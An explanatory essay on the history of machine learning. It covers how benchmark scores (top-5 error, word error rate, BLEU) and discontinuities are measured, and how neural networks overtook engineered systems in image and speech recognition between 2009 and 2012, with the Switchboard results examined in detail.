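# Sudden benchmark jumps and gradual improvement when learned methods replaced engineered ones

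## How a benchmark jump is measured

Between about 2010 and 2016, neural networks displaced older systems in speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. People had designed the key parts of the older systems by hand, whereas neural networks learn their own internal rules from examples. In each field, published scores seemed to improve abruptly when the networks arrived, and writers on AI still cite these episodes when they argue over whether the technology advances in leaps or small steps. The size of each jump depends on what researchers measured, which older system they used for comparison, and how fast the older systems were already improving.

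### Benchmarks, and the move from engineered to learned features

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method. Its organisers publish one set of examples with the correct answers (the training data) and another set without them (the test data). Anyone can build a system using the training data. The organisers then score it on the test data, where memorising the training answers doesn't help.

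In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest that began in 2010, teams trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then sent their answers for the test photographs to an evaluation server (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives more weight to this shared contest than to the size of the dataset, because common training data and a common test made the methods directly comparable. Much earlier, ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran similar "bakeoffs" for speech recognition roughly every year. According to the textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition*, these led laboratories to borrow a lot from each other, since everyone could see which ideas had cut errors the year before. The older systems in such a contest therefore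 kept improving, and a new method had to beat their latest results.

An engineered method is a system whose key features, rules or components people designed, even if some of its parameters were then learned from data. For example, the winning ImageNet entry of 2010 summarised each photograph with SIFT and LBP features, which people had designed to describe local patterns of brightness and texture. It then recoded those summaries and passed them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learned its parameters from data.

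A learned method starts from something close to the raw input, such as pixel values, and adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This adjustment produces the useful features. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute the change in image recognition to plentiful training data, efficient code and graphics processors, which together let researchers do without "multi-stage hand-tuned pipelines". People still choose a network's overall design and its training settings, so learned and engineered methods differ only in degree.

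### Three scores

Top-5 error, the main score for ImageNet, is the share of test images for which none of a system's five guesses matches the official label. The contest allowed five guesses because each photograph has only one official label but may show several things. If the label is "strawberry" and the picture also contains an apple, a system cannot tell which one to name. The organisers also tried a stricter one-guess version and one that penalised near misses less, such as confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so after 2011 the contest used only top-5 error. The gaps between entries could still differ from one measure to another, and the size of a jump depends on those gaps.

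Word error rate (WER) is the usual score in speech recognition. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "please send the report to Anna" and the system writes "please send a report Anna now". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "to" and inserted "now", which makes three errors over six spoken words, a WER of 50%. *Automatic Speech Recognition* gives an example from a real telephone call, with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion over 13 words, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. It also counts a missing "of" the same as a missing "Tuesday". Researchers usually tidy both transcripts before counting, for instance by dropping "um" or treating "$100" and "one hundred dollars" as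 identical. Two laboratories with different tidying rules can therefore report different error rates for the same output.

Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. Most of the field adopted BLEU, a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with one or more human reference translations.

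1. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, find the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as often as it appears in any one reference. Without that cap, the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7.
2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, that is, multiply them and take the fourth root.
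3. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c the output length.

If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the cat is on a mat", the output matches on five of six single words, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.537. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and BLEU is 0.537, or 53.7 on the 0-to-100 scale that researchers now normally use. One wrong article in six words lowers the score by 46 points. The fragment "the cat is on" scores higher, at 60.7, because every sequence in it matches and the penalty for its length is only e^(−0.5). Because of oddities like this, Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to agree with human judgement only on average over a whole test corpus.

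The BLEU trial compared five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three by machines and two by people. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with ratings from native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, and at 0.96 with ratings from bilingual judges. But five is a small sample, and the bilingual judges could not reliably distinguish the two human translators, whose BLEU scores were 19.3 and 25.7. The score also depends on the number of reference translations. The same translation that scored 25.7 against two references scored 34.7 against four. A BLEU gain is therefore meaningful only when both systems are scored on the same test set against the same references.

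All of these scores are averages over a finite test set, so a small gap may be luck. Researchers check by splitting the test set into parts and seeing whether one system consistently scores higher across them. This shows whether a gain exists, but the size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure it.

### The same gain on different scales

Imagine one system that cuts a benchmark's error from 50% to 49%, and another that cuts it from 2% to 1%.

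| Way of expressing the gain | 50% to 49% | 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute points | 1 | 1 |
| Relative error reduction (fall ÷ old error) | 2% | 50% |
| Rise in log₂(1 ÷ error) | 0.03 | 1 |
| Rise in 1 ÷ error | 0.04 | 50 |

The two gains are equal in absolute points, but the second is about 34 times the first on the logarithmic scale and 1,225 times the first on the reciprocal scale.

No scale is inherently correct, but raw percentages are a poor guide once accuracy nears 100%. In *more on progress in image recognition*, the blogger srconstantin (2017) withdrew an earlier conclusion, based on accuracy figures, that progress in image recognition was slowing. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten however fast errors disappear. The negative logarithm of the error rate has no such ceiling, and it rises in a straight line if errors fall by the same fraction each year.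 AI Impacts' case study *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* similarly argues that cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so the logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate is more likely than the raw percentage to follow a straight line over time.

A competent human translator can score 26 or 35 BLEU, so the distance from a score to 100 is not an error rate, and its logarithm would mean little. Translation gains therefore have to stay in BLEU points, which depend on the reference translations used.

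### Counting a jump in years

Relative error reduction still doesn't account for how fast a field was already improving. A 20% cut is much more remarkable after a decade of 2% cuts than after a series of 20% cuts. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* addresses this by converting the gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. The group calls a result a discontinuity when it is well above the earlier trend.

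Measuring a jump starts with choosing a metric, and there are always several options. For the cotton gin, one could measure pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost of the cleaned cotton, or injuries. The researchers often chose based on the available data, though they avoided metrics that someone could construct just to contain a jump.

They then estimate the prior trend, treating it as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They calculate the old rate as the average rate of progress between the two endpoints of a suitable stretch of the record, rather than fitting a line to all the data. A candidate jump needs at least two earlier data points, because fewer would not give a rate to compare it with.

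Next they divide the new gain by the old yearly rate, which gives the gain in years, and subtract the years that actually passed:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ old yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, the discontinuity is zero if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole expected gain at once.

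AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It separately labels a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear break from an established trend. This label filters out many of the unsurprising jumps that appear when records are sparse or erratic. Only 20 of the group's 88 discontinuities of ten years or more were labeled robust.

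The measured size of a jump depends heavily on that judgement and on the assumed shape of the curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the record of Royal Navy ships better.

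The thresholds also work poorly for young benchmarks. Suppose the best error rate is 20% and has been falling by two points a year. A perfect system next year would make ten years' progress in one, a discontinuity of nine years, which is too small to count as moderate. A benchmark measured by raw error can therefore be solved outright without a discontinuity of more than ten years. The logarithmic scale removes this limit on the size of a discontinuity. The choice of scale also affects real cases. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity from the 2012 ImageNet winner at three, four or six years, depending on whether it uses raw error, the logarithm or the reciprocal.

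### A step or a steeper slope

After a sudden improvement, progress may return to its old pace or continue at a faster one. Here are two invented benchmarks, with the best error rate in each year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 30% | 29% | 28% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
| Change of slope | 30% | 29% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 19% |

Both series start by improving one point a year. The step series improves seven points in year 4, a discontinuity of six years, and then returns to its old rate. The other improves only three points in year 4, a discontinuity of two years, but continues at that rate every year after. Someone who looked only at years 3 and 6 would see both fall from 28% to 19%, but by year 9 the step series should reach 16% and the other 10%.

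A jump and a faster rate of progress can also occur together. In 1987 researchers found that YBa₂Cu₃O₇ loses all electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors. AI Impacts counts this as a 140-year discontinuity, but the record temperature also began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace thinks the change in rate is the more basic event and the jump was the first part of it, and says much the same of the Egyptian pyramids.

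It takes later data to distinguish a one-time jump from the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprising results in a row before it assumes a faster trend, and starts the new trend at the third point. Under this cautious approach, nobody could have made the distinction with much confidence in the year a famous result came out.

### Three checks on a reported jump

Three checks help establish how much of a reported jump is real: which baseline the new system beat, how long and steady the earlier trend was, and whether the new system and the baseline had the same data, computing power and tuning.

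The baseline is the system or score against which researchers measure a gain, and they often have some freedom in choosing it. Suppose a new network reaches 15% error. That is a 40% relative reduction from the researchers' own older system at 25%, but only a 25% relative reduction from another laboratory's published result of 20%. The right comparison is usually with the best engineered system of the same date, scored on the same test with the same text-tidying rules or reference translations.

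Two earlier results give a rate of improvement, but they can't show whether that rate was steady or changing, because any two points lie on a straight line. The ImageNet contest had run for only two years when the neural network won it, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous for that reason. The same drop would be far more informative after a long, smooth record.

Matching the resources is the most laborious check. Builders adjust a system's settings by trial and error, and they tend to spend more effort on the new system than on the old one. The new system may also have had more examples to learn from. Ideally someone reruns the old method with the new resources. Russakovsky and colleagues could do part of this for object detection, a harder ImageNet task in which a system must also mark where each object is. The winning score, out of 100, rose from 22.6 in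 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the training data had also grown. When the 2013 winner, a system from a University of Amsterdam team, was retrained on the larger 2014 detection set with no other change, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3. The team's new system scored 32.0 on the same set. More data therefore accounted for 3.7 points of this team's gain, and a year of other changes accounted for the remaining 5.7. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed those 5.7 points to better algorithms, though the two systems may still have differed in computing power and hours of tuning.

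## Neural network results on small benchmarks before 2012

Neural networks had been setting records on smaller benchmarks since at least 2009, before their best-known results on large ones in 2011 and 2012. If those early records clearly foreshadowed the later jumps, the jumps came partly from applying a familiar method to larger benchmarks, and a careful observer could have expected them.

### Digits, toys and tiny photographs

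MNIST is a set of grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In March 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, reduced the error rate to 0.35%, a result they reported in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used a very simple kind of network, a stack of fully connected layers, and trained it with back-propagation, a decades-old procedure that calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error and adjusts it. The scale was new. The network had 12 million weights, and the researchers distorted the digits afresh on every pass through the data, so hardly any image appeared twice. Training took 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, a graphics card (GPU) made for video games, which ran back-propagation about 40 times faster than an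 ordinary processor.

The previous record was 0.39%, so the improvement came to four digits out of 10,000. That is weak evidence, because a count of 35 errors would vary by about six from one test set to another through chance alone. AI Impacts calculates an eight-year discontinuity from those four digits. The record had fallen by only 0.01 points between 2003 and 2006, so at that rate the next 0.04 points would have taken twelve years, and they took four. The old record also belonged to a learned method. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, had reached 0.40% in 2003 and 0.39% in 2006.

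In January 2011 the group moved to convolutional networks and newer cards, the GTX 480 and 580, and took the lead on two object recognition benchmarks. One was NORB, a set of stereo pictures of toys in five categories, with only five toys per category for training. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reported an average error of 2.53% over 100 training runs. A neural network had also set the previous record of 2.87%. The group's runs ranged from 1.72% to 3.69% depending only on the random starting weights, so a rival's single published score is weak evidence of which design was better. The record also depended on a fixed layer of hand-designed contrast filters in front of the network, without which the error was 4.71%.

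The other benchmark, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square. Neural networks and non-neural methods repeatedly surpassed each other's best results on it.

Krizhevsky (2010), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, cut the error from 25.5% to 21.1% using layer-wise unsupervised pre-training. This method trains the first layer alone to model unlabelled inputs, then trains the second layer on the first layer's outputs, and so on. Ordinary training with labels then adjusts all the layers together. Krizhevsky pre-trained on 1.6 million unlabelled web images for 45 hours and fine-tuned for another 36, on a GTX 280. The unlabelled set included 13.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, but he did not use their labels in pre-training.

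The system he overtook used sparse coding, which describes each image patch as a mixture of a few entries from a dictionary. These systems learned the dictionary from data, but people designed most of the steps around it. A related single-layer method regained the lead in late 2010 with an error rate of 20.40%. Cireşan and colleagues reached 19.51% in January 2011, and another single-layer method reached 18.50% later that year.

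In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported an error of 11.21%, a relative reduction of 39%. The method averaged the predictions of eight ten-layer networks. The four networks trained on the original images had an average error of 15.91%, so a single network accounts for about 2.6 of the 7.3 points gained, and combining networks accounts for the other 4.7. A fairer comparison would have averaged several copies of the rival method too.

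### Traffic signs and Chinese characters

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark was a 2011 contest with more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, cropped from video taken from a moving car. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes the first stage, in which teams trained on about half of the images and submitted answers for a quarter. The IDSIA team won with an error of 1.02%, using a convolutional network trained on four GTX 580 graphics cards. The team combined it with a small network that used HOG features, an engineered summary of edge directions. The HOG features probably weren't decisive, because a team from New York University came within 0.01 percentage points using raw pixels. The best engineered entry, a support vector machine on HOG features, had an error of 2.12%, about twice the winner's, although its accuracy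 was only 1.1 points lower.

The organisers also tested people. Thirty-six volunteers labelled 350 images each, and each image went to only one person. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the IDSIA work, gives the volunteers' error as 1.19% in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The network beat the human average by about 20 images out of 12,500. Teams could see their scores immediately and submit again, and some submitted many small variations, which risks tuning a system to the test set. The organisers limited teams to ten submissions and later held a second stage with fresh images. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that the convolutional networks outperformed the volunteers again. Cireşan and colleagues put their system's error on the benchmark at 0.54%, half the human rate and a third of the next best system's.

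Their February 2012 paper also contains a less famous result on a large dataset of isolated handwritten Chinese characters, with 3,755 classes and 938,679 training images. All earlier methods on this dataset began with designed feature extraction, and the best had an error rate of 10.01%. Their network worked from raw pixels and reached 6.5%. One pass through the data took 3.4 hours on their GPU, and they estimated that training without the GPU would have taken over a year.

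### Speech sounds, voice search and handwriting

The standard speech recogniser of the time was the GMM-HMM. Its hidden Markov model (HMM) represents speech as a sequence of hidden states, roughly the beginnings, middles and ends of sounds. Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) estimate how well each state fits a short slice of audio, but a neural network can make these estimates instead.

In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (2009), Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton applied a neural network to TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences used to test how well systems identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. They pre-trained the network layer by layer, using recordings of 462 speakers and one GPU of an Nvidia Tesla S1070. Its phone error rate was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method and 27.3% for a strong hidden Markov model. The 23.0% was the lowest test score among several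 versions of the network. Other versions with four or five layers scored between 23.4% and 24.0%, which would reduce the lead over the best earlier method to between 0.4 and 1 point. They also noted that a neural system from 2006 had reached 21.48%, but on a larger test set and with different sound units, so the scores aren't comparable.

Lee and Lee (2011), who were outside the Toronto group, called the result "remarkable" in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition* and tried to improve the design. By then the Toronto group had lowered the error to 20.5% in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, by Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues.

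*Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012), submitted in September 2010, went beyond recognising phones in read sentences to recognising whole queries spoken to Microsoft's Bing voice search. The queries were requests for businesses and averaged 2.1 words, and the system had a vocabulary of 65,000 words. With 24 hours of training speech, a GMM-HMM got 63.8% of the queries entirely right and the neural network system got 69.6%, a 16% relative reduction in error. Training took about four days on a Tesla C1060 card, and the group estimated that it would have taken three months without one.

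The baseline was reasonably strong. Dahl and colleagues tuned it on separate development data and trained it with a method that directly penalises wrong sounds. A simpler version scored 60.4%, while another group's system had reached 62.9% with 130 hours of transcribed speech and about 2,000 more hours that users had confirmed with a click. If the two setups were otherwise alike, the extra data raised the older method's accuracy by 2.5 points, less than half of the network's gain.

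Adding layers improved the score less than changing what the network predicted. On the paper's development data, where the GMM-HMM scored 65.5%, a network with one hidden layer scored 59.3% when it predicted simple sound states. Having it predict senones instead, which are pieces of sounds that depend on the neighbouring sounds, raised the score to 68.1%. Four more layers raised it to 70.3%. Senones came from the engineered systems, so the largest improvement came from combining a network with ideas developed for the method it was replacing. A GMM-HMM also supplied the initial alignment of labels with audio.

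Neural networks won some of their earliest contests in handwriting recognition. In 2009, Alex Graves and Schmidhuber won competitions in connected handwriting with recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. Connected handwriting is harder to recognize than MNIST digits because it isn't already split into separate characters.

The next table collects the other results. The asterisks mark comparisons in which the older record also belonged to a neural network.

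| Benchmark and date | Training data | New error | Best earlier or rival error | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT phones, 2009 | 462 speakers | 23.0% | 24.4% | 6% |
| MNIST digits, March 2010 | 60,000 images | 0.35% | 0.39%* | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, August 2010 | 50,000 images, plus 1.6 million unlabelled | 21.1% | 25.5% | 17% |
| Voice search, submitted September 2010 | 24 hours | 30.4% | 36.2% | 16% |
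| NORB toys, January 2011 | 5 toys per category | 2.53% | 2.87%* | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, January 2011 | 50,000 images | 19.51% | 20.40% | 4% |
| Traffic signs, first stage, 2011 | about 26,600 images | 1.02% | 2.12% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, February 2012 | 50,000 images | 11.21% | 18.50% | 39% |
| Chinese characters, February 2012 | 938,679 images | 6.5% | 10.01% | 35% |

### Why many researchers discounted these results

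The images were small. A photograph 256 pixels square has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture and usually contains more clutter. Most of the benchmarks also had ten classes or fewer, whereas ImageNet had 1,000. People who built deep networks acknowledged the difficulty. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues wrote that scaling such models to full-sized images "remains a difficult problem", and offered their own design as a remedy. In *Factored 3-Way Restricted Boltzmann Machines For Modeling Natural Images* (2010), Ranzato, Krizhevsky and Hinton acknowledged that deep belief nets, which were pre-trained, had worked on handwritten characters but had proved harder to apply to real images.

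Cireşan and colleagues called MNIST "an almost solved problem", since many of the remaining errors were digits that a person might misread too. In March 2011 they lowered the record error rate to 0.31%. They wrote in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) that nobody else had substantially improved the record for seven years. That could mean that the new method succeeded where others had stalled, or just that few people were still trying.

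Older researchers had also seen neural networks disappoint. Dahl and colleagues recount that combinations of networks and HMMs looked promising for large-vocabulary speech recognition in the mid-1990s. These hybrids beat GMM-HMMs on some tasks, but only slightly. It was hard to make good use of more than two hidden layers, and GMM-HMMs were much easier to train in parallel on many computers. Around 1999 the field largely switched to using networks to supply extra features to a GMM-HMM. Researchers who remembered this had fair reason to wait for a large test before making much of a 1.4-point improvement on TIMIT.

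These were good reasons to doubt the results of 2009 and 2010. They were weaker reasons to doubt the traffic sign results, where the network made half as many errors as the best engineered entry, and even weaker reasons to doubt the Chinese character results.

### Could anyone have foreseen the later jumps?

Some researchers predicted bigger successes. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their approach "obviously holds great promise" for other visual problems. In January 2011 they judged their convolutional networks the best adaptive image recognisers, provided that a large enough labelled dataset existed. ImageNet was already available. Dahl and colleagues speculated that a single GPU could train a system like theirs on 2,000 hours of speech in about 50 days. Both groups were right about the importance of large datasets and GPUs, but inventors often expect their inventions to generalise,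 and neither group estimated how far errors would fall.

Extrapolating from the scores alone, without the forecasts, would have led to different predictions at different times. Up to January 2011, the image networks had beaten the previous best by 4% to 17%, sometimes losing the lead a few months later, which would have suggested a close contest on ImageNet. By February 2012, the error reductions were between a third and a half on several benchmarks, and results on Chinese characters had removed two of the main objections, about the amount of data and the number of classes. Nobody had yet shown that the method would work on large, cluttered photographs, since the images in CIFAR-10 were cluttered but small. Still, it was reasonable to expect a GPU-trained convolutional network to do very well on ImageNet, and possibly to win by a lot. A network of this type won later that year, so the strong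 evidence came less than a year ahead.

Schmidhuber's survey supports a more gradual view of the history. It describes the GPU-trained convolutional networks as "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", because their components were much older. This is probably right about the ideas, but it doesn't mean the scores were predictable. Researchers had known the components for many years, but no one could say when computers would be fast enough for them to win.

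It is also easy in hindsight to pick out the small-benchmark results that pointed to later progress. In the second half of 2011, a method with a single layer of features led on CIFAR-10, and someone who trusted the leaderboard would have favored that approach. Techniques did not always transfer even between small benchmarks. Contrast filters nearly halved the error on NORB but raised it on CIFAR-10, from 20.3% to 21.4%. Distorting the training images greatly improved results on images of digits but seemed to worsen them on images of toys.

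The most misleading success was probably layer-wise pre-training. It featured in the TIMIT record, in Krizhevsky's CIFAR-10 result, in the 2006 MNIST record and in voice search. Dahl and colleagues described unsupervised pre-training as "generally helpful, rarely hurtful, and sometimes essential", and cited evidence that its benefit would not fade with more data. A sensible forecaster in 2010 might well have concluded that pre-training was the breakthrough and that large unlabelled collections were the resource to gather. Yet the IDSIA records did without it. By 2012 Cireşan and colleagues were arguing that networks with enough labelled data didn't need it, though it might help with small datasets, and the network that won ImageNet that year didn't use it either. (Today's language models do pre-train on unlabelled text, but they train all their layers together.)

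At the start of 2011, there was less evidence for neural networks in speech recognition than there was for images a year later. The only result on a realistic task came from training on 24 hours of recordings, when large systems often used more than 1,000 hours. Pre-training had added 1.4 points to a two-layer network in that experiment, and more data might have helped the GMM-HMM catch up. It was unclear whether the 16% reduction in error would hold on a larger task until later in 2011, when Microsoft researchers tried a similar system on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations.

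## The 2011 drop in Switchboard word error rate

The Microsoft researchers applied the voice-search design to whole conversations instead of short queries, and increased the training speech from 24 hours to 309. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that a neural network cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone speech from 27.4% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 33%. But the same laboratory had an older system without a neural network that scored 18.6% on that test.

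### Transcribing telephone calls

The Switchboard calls, which date from the 1990s, are conversations between two strangers about an assigned topic. Such speech is hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and slur common words. According to *Learning string edit distance*, recognisers in the summer of 1996 had a word error rate above 45% on Switchboard, while the same technology had a rate below 5% on text read aloud.

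The 2011 result used two test sets from NIST, the US standards institute. The Switchboard half of Hub5'00, a set from 2000, has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. The Microsoft group used it for development, so they could adjust their system to it. One half of RT03S, a set from 2003, comes from Fisher, a later collection of similar calls, and the other half is Switchboard calls made on cell phones. The group kept the Fisher half for the final test, so the well-known "Switchboard" word error rates of 27.4% and 18.5% are scores on Fisher calls.

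Both systems in that comparison split the audio into short frames and describe each frame with 39 acoustic measurements. For every frame o, they calculate p(o | s), the likelihood of those measurements if the speaker is in the middle of senone s. Senones are the pieces of sounds that the voice-search system also predicted, and these two systems use 9,304 of them. The hidden Markov model, a pronunciation dictionary and a model of likely word sequences then turn these likelihoods into a transcript. The two systems differ only in how they calculate p(o | s).

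The GMM-HMM describes each senone with 40 bell-shaped curves and adds them up:

p(o | s) = Σₖ wₖ N(o; μₖ, σₖ²)

Here wₖ is the weight of curve k, μₖ its centre and σₖ² its spread. Each senone has its own set of curves, giving 29.4 million parameters in total. In a short summary with the same title as the 2011 paper, Yu, Seide and Li (2012) explain that these mixtures work poorly on large inputs, such as several consecutive frames at once.

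The DNN-HMM takes in 11 frames together, the current one and five on each side. It passes these 429 numbers through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the layer below and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The last layer gives P(s | o), the probability of each senone given the sound, whereas the hidden Markov model needs the likelihood of the sound given the senone. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

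p(o | s) = P(s | o) × p(o) ÷ P(s)

P(s) is the senone's share of the training frames. p(o) is the same for every senone, so the recogniser can ignore it. All senones share the hidden layers, so speech from one senone helps train the features that the others use.

As in voice search, a GMM-HMM first labelled every training frame with a senone. The group pre-trained the network, trained it on those labels, used it to relabel the speech, and then trained it further.

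### One network and two baselines

Yu and colleagues give results for five test sets. The last column shows results for the best GMM-HMM the laboratory had ever built, which they tested on three of the five sets.

| Test | GMM-HMM, 309 hours, one pass | DNN-HMM, 309 hours, one pass | Relative reduction | Best older system, 2,000 hours, several passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT03S, Fisher half | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% | 18.6% |
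| RT03S, cell-phone half | 37.6% | 27.5% | 27% | 25.2% |
| Hub5'00, Switchboard half | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% | 17.1% |
| Voicemail | 30.8% | 22.9% | 26% | – |
| Teleconferences | 33.9% | 24.4% | 28% | – |

With the same speech and a single pass, the network was clearly better than the 309-hour GMM-HMM, which was a reasonable system of its kind. The group had trained the GMM-HMM discriminatively, adjusting it to favour the correct transcript over likely wrong ones, and had found that using more than 40 curves per senone didn't help. The network was also better on voicemail and teleconferences, which differ a lot from the training calls.

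Unlike either 309-hour system, the laboratory's best older system trained on about 2,000 hours of calls, used 72 curves per senone, adapted to each speaker, processed each call several times and combined different versions of the transcript by voting. The network's error rate was 0.1 points lower than this system's on the Fisher half of RT03S and 1.0 point lower on Hub5'00, but 2.3 points higher on the cell-phone half of RT03S. The simple average of the two RT03S halves was 21.9% for the older system and 23.0% for the network.

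The one-point lead on Hub5'00 is also less certain than it looks, because 36 of the 40 test speakers appear, in other calls, in the 309-hour training set. Seide, Li and colleagues acknowledged this overlap in a follow-up paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (2011). They were reassured because each change to the network had similar effects on the Fisher calls, where no speakers overlap. That is good evidence that the improvement over the 309-hour baseline was real, but the overlap may still have helped the network more than it helped a system trained largely on Fisher calls.

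Other laboratories had also published scores at this level years earlier. Seide and colleagues cite error rates of about 17% to 18% on similar test sets, from systems trained on 2,000 hours of speech and described in a 2006 journal issue. So the lowest published error rate for telephone speech fell little, if at all, in 2011.

The other way to read these numbers is that the network matched a mature system while using about a seventh as much training speech and a much simpler recognition process. Speaker adaptation usually means transcribing a call, using the transcript to estimate what is distinctive about the speaker's voice, and then transcribing the call again. The network did none of this, so it had obvious room to improve with more data and extra passes.

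Training on more data would have been slow, however. The network trained on 309 hours of speech took about 30 days on one or two Nvidia Tesla cards. At that speed, 2,000 hours would have taken more than six months, far longer than the 50 days Dahl and colleagues had guessed for their smaller system. Training was therefore harder than before, even though recognition was simpler. Seide and colleagues named training speed as the main obstacle to wider use.

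I think both readings are right. In 2011, people deciding what to work on next had a strong reason to switch, even though those who wanted the most accurate transcripts had little reason to.

### Which changes reduced the error

Seide and colleagues also built up the network in steps and scored each version on Hub5'00, where the GMM-HMM had an error rate of 23.6%. Replacing the curves with a network that had one hidden layer and took a single frame as input raised the error to 26.0%. Adding the five neighbouring frames on each side lowered it to 22.4%, and rearranging roughly the same number of parameters into seven layers lowered it to 17.1%. Relabelling the training speech with the network itself gave 16.4%. Setting about two-thirds of the weights to zero and continuing to train the rest gave 16.1%.

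Depth therefore accounts for 5.3 of the 7.5 points between the GMM-HMM and the final network. Extra width could not replace it, because a single hidden layer with 16,000 units still scored 22.1%. Going beyond seven layers hardly helped, as networks with nine and eleven layers both scored 17.0%. However, the size of each contribution depends partly on the order of the steps. The group added the neighbouring frames before the extra layers, and a deep network that saw only one frame might have gained much less from depth.

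Depth mattered far more on Switchboard than in voice search, where predicting senones had made the largest difference. All of the Switchboard networks predicted senones, so these steps don't show how much that choice contributed. Switchboard also had far more speech to train on, which may have let the extra layers learn more.

Pre-training mattered much less. Without it, networks with two or three hidden layers did nearly two points worse, but the seven-layer network was only 0.3 points worse. A different method, which added layers one at a time and briefly trained each version on the labels, beat the original pre-training by up to 0.3 points.

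### Giving both systems the same refinements

The 33% comparison was uneven in two ways. Neither system adapted to speakers, which probably hurt the GMM-HMM more because its adaptation techniques were well developed. On the other hand, only the GMM-HMM had sequence training, a form of discriminative training that scores whole sentences against competing transcripts. The network was trained to label one frame at a time. Later experiments removed both differences.

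In the follow-up paper, Seide and colleagues added the standard GMM-HMM refinements one by one and gave the network those that applied to it. HLDA compresses 52 acoustic measurements into the 39 most useful. VTLN stretches or squeezes the frequency scale to allow for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. The last refinement further transforms the measurements for each speaker.

| Refinements, added in order (Hub5'00) | GMM-HMM | Network, one hidden layer | Network, seven hidden layers |
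|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| HLDA | 26.5% | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| Discriminative training | 23.6% | – | – |
| VTLN | 21.5% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Speaker transformation | 20.4% | 21.5% | 16.4% |

The refinements together cut the GMM-HMM's error by 29% but the deep network's by only about 4%. Seide and colleagues had expected HLDA to be redundant, since a network can combine measurements itself, but they were surprised that the deep network also gained so little from VTLN. The network with one hidden layer gained 7%, so depth seems to have let the larger one learn to allow for differences in vocal tracts. This is unusually direct evidence of a learned method reproducing what an engineered one had done.

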